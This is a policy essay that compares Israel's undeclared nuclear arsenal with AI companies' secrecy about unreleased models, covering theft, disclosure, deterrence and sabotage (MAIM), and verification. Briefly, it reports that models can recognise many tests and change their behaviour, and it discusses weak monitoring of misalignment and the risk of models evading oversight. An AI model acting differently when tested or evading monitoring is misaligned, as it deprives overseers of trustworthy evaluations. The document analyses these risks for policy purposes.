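The most practical reason for keeping a model out of reach is the risk of theft. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could copy the files that hold them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that selling access to the model creates further openings. A rival can train a smaller model to imitate the original's outputs, and researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on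 protecting weights, told the magazine that nobody had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers could not extract sensitive information from it.

This is a good argument for restricting access to a model, but a weaker one for concealing that the model exists. The most capable state espionage organisations employ more than 1,000 people, including hackers and recruiters of human agents, and would probably take an interest in a leading AI company even if it had not announced a new model.

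Misuse is a stronger reason to conceal details, because someone who learned how to exploit the cryptographic weaknesses could do harm immediately. Even a bare admission helps attackers a little, since they learn that there is something to find. The companies accepted that risk because defenders needed a reason to hurry, and both have moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, keeping the methods secret only delays adversaries, and the value of that delay depends on how quickly everyone else replaces the vulnerable systems.

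Silence might also reduce the pressure on rivals to race. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying that they might relax their safeguards if others did so. A company that hears of a rival's breakthrough has more reason to relax its safeguards, so an undisclosed breakthrough may do less damage. Brundage does not draw that conclusion. He wants rigorous safety and security standards whose adoption others can verify, which would require more openness. The companies' conduct also counts against the argument, since a developer worried about provoking its rivals would be unlikely to advertise what its unreleased models can do in mathematics.

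A commercial motive is easier to find. Delaney and Acharya observe that a company whose model speeds up AI research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. The incentive to keep models in-house grows as they get better at this work.

### The case for disclosure

AI policy researchers Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya regard hidden internal models as both America's greatest technological advantage and a neglected vulnerability. Internal models are the first to acquire dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, yet the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see them. The models also increasingly help to build their successors, so an intruder's tampering or a flaw that developers missed could corrupt later models.

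Delaney and Acharya do not expect competition to solve this. Security is expensive and slows research, and some of the benefit goes to rivals, for instance when one company fixes a bug in software that the whole industry uses. If a company waits for a breach before spending more, it may be too late, because good security takes time to build. They therefore want the US government to require more information about companies' most capable internal systems, including how they are used and protected. They also want government testers to examine models earlier in development.

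Later events have supported their claim that a model can cause harm before its release. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Delaney and Acharya also see the months between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its release as an "adaptation buffer" in which society can prepare, for example by letting security firms use the new model first to find and patch flaws. The cryptographic findings are a fair but easy test of this idea, because moving to post-quantum standards is the remedy whichever algorithm is weak. A newly discovered route to a biological weapon might have no general remedy, and a warning without details would be much less useful.

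A separate argument, mostly about the government's framework, concerns the public's interest in oversight. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, calls such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House in September to publish the framework's text. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while the government largely left open-source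 developers out of the preview.

Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit, and officials have a plausible reason to hide the thresholds. A developer that knew exactly what the tests measured could train a model to score just below the limit. But that does not explain why the government also withheld the record of the framework's legal basis. It claimed privilege over internal deliberations and legal advice, and did not claim that releasing the record would endanger national security.

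### Kreps on the danger of a long wait

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, wants more openness for a different reason. In the RAND collection, she writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. Kreps thinks the greater danger is the period before AGI arrives, when governments do not know how close their rivals are to building it. Most warnings about a race to AGI focus instead on what such a system could do.

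Her argument starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. When one state builds up its defences, a rival that cannot tell whether the purpose is defensive will assume it is not and build up too. Each may then strike first for fear of facing a stronger opponent later. AI makes this worse because progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters, with no missiles to count. The longer the uncertainty lasts, the more chances there are for a mistake. Kreps compares the situation to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

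Kreps concludes that a faster move to AGI could be safer, provided others can watch it happen. Governments and competing companies would need enough evidence to follow progress, such as published evaluations and the amount of computing power developers use. She does not ask anyone to publish models or admit inspectors. She also hopes AGI would reduce misunderstanding by helping leaders forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

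Brundage's chapter gives the main reply. He thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies to neglect safety, and that pressure to move fast is already shortening the time they spend on outside testing. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays silent may be at a disadvantage. China, for example, might decide that secrecy served it better than openness.

Her cases for visibility and for speed can be separated, and the case for visibility is stronger. If uncertainty causes miscalculation, better information should help at any pace. By her own reasoning, a fast race with poor information would be the worst outcome, and it may also be the most likely, because competition gives companies and states more to hide. The historical parallel is also loose, because the crises over Berlin and Korea had much to do with territory and might have happened even if each side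 had known exactly what weapons the other had.

Kreps's view also seems to conflict with Baliga and Sjöström's finding that doubt about a small state's weapons can reduce its incentive to build them. But in their game only the small state decides whether to arm, so its opponent cannot respond to doubt by building more. The United States and China can both respond to doubt about each other's AI by speeding up their own development, so Kreps's account fits their rivalry better.

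### Confidential disclosure

A developer can also tell a government or an independent reviewer what capabilities it has without telling the public. This would meet many of the demands for disclosure with little risk of helping thieves. Delaney and Acharya mostly want this kind of transparency, as do some people in the industry. In a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026, *AI and International Security*) argue that security planners need better information from AI laboratories, much as Cold War planners needed it from nuclear scientists. They imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at today's pace, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might be easy to find. A navy that learned of the change only when the results became public would have no time to adapt.

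The cryptographic findings are the clearest recent example of confidential disclosure and its main weakness. The companies consulted US officials on "what to disclose and when", so everyone else had to rely on what the companies and one government chose to reveal. The joint statement does not mention telling any other government, although people worldwide use the same cryptography.

An independent reviewer can reduce this problem. On 20 October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic let METR see examples withheld from the public version of its risk report, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk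 was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Voluntary promises have the same limitation. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

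Legal duties to report on internal deployment are still limited. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models, normally before they put the model on the European market. The Act's preamble largely excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, so a company might not have to report on a model it never puts on sale. The American framework may have a similar gap, because the executive order calls for previews before release.

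California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, covers models even if they are never released. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. If OpenAI or Anthropic kept its best model in-house for good, it would still have to report to California, but the public would not see these summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests.

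## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI companies acknowledge the existence of most of what they are known to withhold, whereas Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The comparison might still fit narrower cases, such as a dangerous capability that outsiders infer but the system's owner will not discuss, or a powerful system that a government builds for itself. Israel's silence has worked under particular conditions, and AI meets some of them much better than others.

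### Do outsiders believe in the capability?

Israel's nuclear weapons deter because its enemies are sure they exist. That belief grew firmer over decades and rested on physical evidence, from the reactor that American officials identified in 1960 to Vanunu's photographs, published in 1986.

Belief in undeclared AI is less uniform than belief in Israel's arsenal. OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have unreleased models because both companies publicise mathematics that the models produced. The evidence for particular dangerous abilities is weaker and consists mostly of anonymous accounts like those in the Axios report. If a government has a powerful system that it has told nobody about, that system is simply a secret and deters no one.

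Good evidence does not always persuade people. American and British weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test, but some senior officials in Washington still would not believe that the American monopoly was over, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. The signs of an advanced AI system would be much fainter. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. A government with that view could have accurate intelligence about an American model and not be frightened by it.

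An agency that can break a rival's codes wants the rival to suspect nothing, so it needs secrecy, and the history of amimut is of little use to it. For an owner that does want to deter rivals, what matters is what officials in rival governments believe. Only those governments' internal assessments could show this, and historians had to wait decades for the American files on Dimona.

### Does belief deter or provoke?

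Defenders of Israel's policy assume that an enemy who believes in the bomb is less likely to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue nearly the opposite about AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so great powers will sabotage a rival's attempt to build it, by covert means or cyberattack if they can and by bombing data centres as a last resort. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), expect it to arise by default, and want governments to make it more stable.

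An example with invented numbers shows how this reverses the logic of deterrence. Suppose a preventive attack costs the attacker 5 and averts a loss of 20 if the rival's project would otherwise have succeeded. If the attacker puts the chance of success at *p*, it expects to gain

20*p* − 5.

The attacker's expected gain is positive once *p* exceeds 25%. At 10% the attacker expects to lose 3 and holds back. At 30% it expects to gain 1, and at 95% it expects to gain 14. The earlier deterrence example had the same threshold, but there stronger belief kept the attacker away because a finished bomb can be used in retaliation. Here stronger belief encourages an attack because the project is unfinished and can still be stopped.

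Israel has acted on this reasoning. It bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and stopping an Iranian bomb is one aim of the present war. Its own programme was at the same vulnerable stage in the 1960s, when Israel relied on a cover story and on American reluctance to press too hard. It adopted opacity afterwards, once it had the means to retaliate.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) states the contrast formally. Suppose a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy with probability π and otherwise brings destruction *D*, and that acting costs *I*. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

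(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *I* = 5 and *D* = 100, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 110 when the strike works half the time, or 950 when it works one time in ten. An arsenal that is likely to survive therefore makes striking first very unattractive. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, there is no such deterrent, because the winner dominates the loser in every field and the loser cannot strike back. This assumes that the winner could also neutralise the loser's existing nuclear weapons, which may be very hard even for an early superintelligence.

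That doubt is among the objections to MAIM that Delaney collects, though he does not endorse all of them. Others amount to changing the numbers in the first example:

- China may fear American retaliation. If that raises the expected cost of an attack from 5 to 15, the threshold rises from 25% to 75%.
- China may expect to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing the model. If that cuts the loss from 20 to 8, the threshold is 62.5%.
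- Sabotage may fail, because the United States could move its work to hardened or scattered sites. If an attack succeeds only half the time, the threshold is 50%.

Delaney also points out that no single event marks the moment to act, as a nuclear strike would. The United States could enlarge its training runs gradually and never give China an obvious reason to intervene. *Refining MAIM*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor.

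Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have said they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how devastating it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also name one fairly specific line, "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own.

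Delaney's own estimate is cautious. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States gets superintelligence alone. If it does, he puts the chance that China acts and delays American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States then backs down also at 60%. Together these give about 25% for the whole sequence. (The match with the thresholds above is a coincidence.)

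If MAIM is even partly right, a state in the lead has good reason to look less advanced than it is. Delaney suggests that the best American strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. Israel gained from its enemies' belief that it had nuclear weapons, but a state leading in AI would want its rivals not to believe it was ahead, so it would need secrecy. However, Hendrycks and Khoja expect an opaque and heavily protected race to cause panic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. Frelinger and Mueller still favour resilience to deter conflict over AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

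None of this has been tested in practice. No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to prevent superintelligence. One documented decision to sabotage a training run, or to hold back after considering it, would be better evidence than further modelling.

### Can outsiders check?

Outsiders have never properly checked Israel's arsenal, but they can put rough limits on its size from the amount of plutonium Dimona could have produced.

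Where states accept inspection, the physical evidence is much better. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of fissile material (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*).

Part of frontier AI is physical too. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips with fissile material and note that satellites can see large data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja add that these buildings are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. A rival can therefore roughly estimate a country's computing power.

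Knowing how much computing power a developer has does not reveal what its models can do. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with far less money and infrastructure than American companies were using, and credited better algorithms for part of the saving. An intelligence service that watched only chips and buildings might mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence, or miss a new design that needed no unusual hardware. Arnold also warns that spying to monitor a rival is hard to tell apart from spying to copy it.

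Direct access to a model would help but would not be enough, because tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, as Rost points out. Models can also recognise many tests, with up to 80% accuracy in research that Rost cites, and adjust their behaviour. So a developer can prove strength by demonstrating it, as the companies have done with mathematics, but has no comparable way to prove weakness or restraint. Nuclear inspectors cannot search a whole country either, but they can check whether its declared material is all accounted for.

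Poor verification suits strategic ambiguity, which relies on keeping others guessing, but it makes Israeli-style opacity harder because outsiders must be confident of a capability without being told about it. To test how serious this problem is, independent analysts could estimate an unreleased model's abilities from chips, electricity use and published research, record the estimates, and compare them with the results once the model is released. If the estimates were usually close, outsiders would have something like the plutonium estimate for AI.

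### Can the capability stay unused?

A nuclear weapon can do its main job in storage. Israel's arsenal does not have to grow or be used to deter an invasion.

AI does very little for its owner until it is used to write software, find security flaws or speed up research, and this use leaves traces. The break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, exposed unreleased models when it affected other people's computers. Wider use would leave many more traces, and an owner that avoided them would give up most of the benefit. A model that only a few hundred people may use will not transform an economy. The Modern War Institute article cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has found that general technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread through an economy, and that a country's skill at absorbing them often matters more than who invented them.

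AI research is the main exception. A company can have a model design its successor inside its own buildings, with few outward signs beyond electricity use and perhaps a change in how many researchers it hires. This is the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter and that rivals have most reason to fear, yet it may be one of the easiest to conceal.

Silence about an AI capability also loses value quickly, because others catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it keeps growing until someone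 releases a better open model.

Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

These figures leave out any lead a company had before it released its model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company had a model for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matched it three months after the release, the company's real lead was seven months. Companies could show how long their leads were by publishing, after a delay, the date each model first reached its scores internally.

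A lead of several months in AI might be decisive or might hardly matter. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubted that one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone caught up. If that happens, past gaps will be a poor guide to future ones. If it doesn't, an undeclared AI capability will lose its value as rivals catch up, whereas Israel's bombs would still deter if a neighbour built some of its own.

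### Who shares the silence?

Israel's silence needs the cooperation of relatively few people, mainly its own press and politicians and the American government.

An AI company has no censor, and people who know its internal debates talk to reporters, as they did to Axios. Even far stricter organisations have leaked secrets. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts how spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. One of them, the physicist Ted Hall, volunteered at 19 because he did not want the Soviets to face nuclear blackmail. The article lists nationalism, money and a belief in open-source software as likely motives for future AI spies, and notes that penalties are lower in private industry.

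Leaks alone would not end opacity, as Vanunu's case showed, but they can persuade a capability's owner that it is better off speaking publicly. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. Officials hoped, among other things, that a clear line between public and secret information would limit disclosures by journalists and tens of thousands of former employees.

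Companies also face outside pressures that the Israeli government can mostly ignore on nuclear matters. Investors want evidence that their money is producing better models, which gives a company reason to publicize its progress. Courts can order it to hand over documents, and California requires reports on the risks of internal use. These pressures make it difficult for a company to refuse for decades to confirm or deny any of its capabilities, though they do not guarantee public disclosure.

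The US government is the closest thing the companies have to a patron like Israel's, since it helped them decide what to say about the cryptographic findings. But silence about Israel's weapons lets the United States avoid openly contradicting its own nonproliferation policy. No comparable rule forbids having a powerful AI model, so a government that learns of one has no need to pretend not to know, and the owner loses little by admitting it. This difference weakens the comparison more than any other, because opacity is worth the trouble only when acknowledgement carries a penalty.

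If the major powers agreed that fully automated AI research would justify sabotage or sanctions, the first country to cross that line would have the same reason as Israel to admit nothing, and its allies, like Washington, would have reason not to ask. It is impossible to know whether they would keep quiet until such a rule exists and a country breaks it.

### Cyber weapons as an intermediate case

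Cyber weapons fall between bombs and AI models. Governments can store them unused, but outsiders cannot count them, and many stop working once the target learns of the flaw they exploit and fixes it. *The Strategic Uses of Ambiguity in Cyberspace* (Libicki, 2011) discusses them alongside Israel's nuclear policy and describes this kind of official silence as a "fig leaf" for other states.

Libicki's main cyber example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in June 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Judging by figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency, it put perhaps 10% of them out of service early and caused a delay of several months at most. Suspicion fell on Israel and the United States, but nobody claimed the attack. Iran at first denied the damage, then admitted in November that the worm had caused trouble. Iran had not visibly retaliated when Libicki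 wrote.

The victim of a cyberattack often has reason to stay silent, because disclosing the attack would reveal its poor security. Similarly, Arab governments benefited from not having to react to Israel's bomb. But ambiguity may not explain why Iran did not retaliate. Libicki points out that Iraq and Syria did not retaliate for the bombing of their reactors either, though there was no doubt about who had bombed them. He also warns that states may become reckless if they never expect to be held responsible for their attacks.

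Libicki writes mostly about attacks that have already happened, so his argument applies less to a stockpile that a government wants others to fear. A government that revealed a particular cyber weapon to prove its strength would probably lose it. The same is true of a single flaw that an AI model finds, which helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms affected by their cryptographic findings.

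A model that can find such flaws remains useful after its owner demonstrates one, because defenders can repair that flaw but the model can still be used to look for others. The owner can therefore advertise the general ability while concealing individual discoveries, and has much less need than Israel to stay silent about having the capability.
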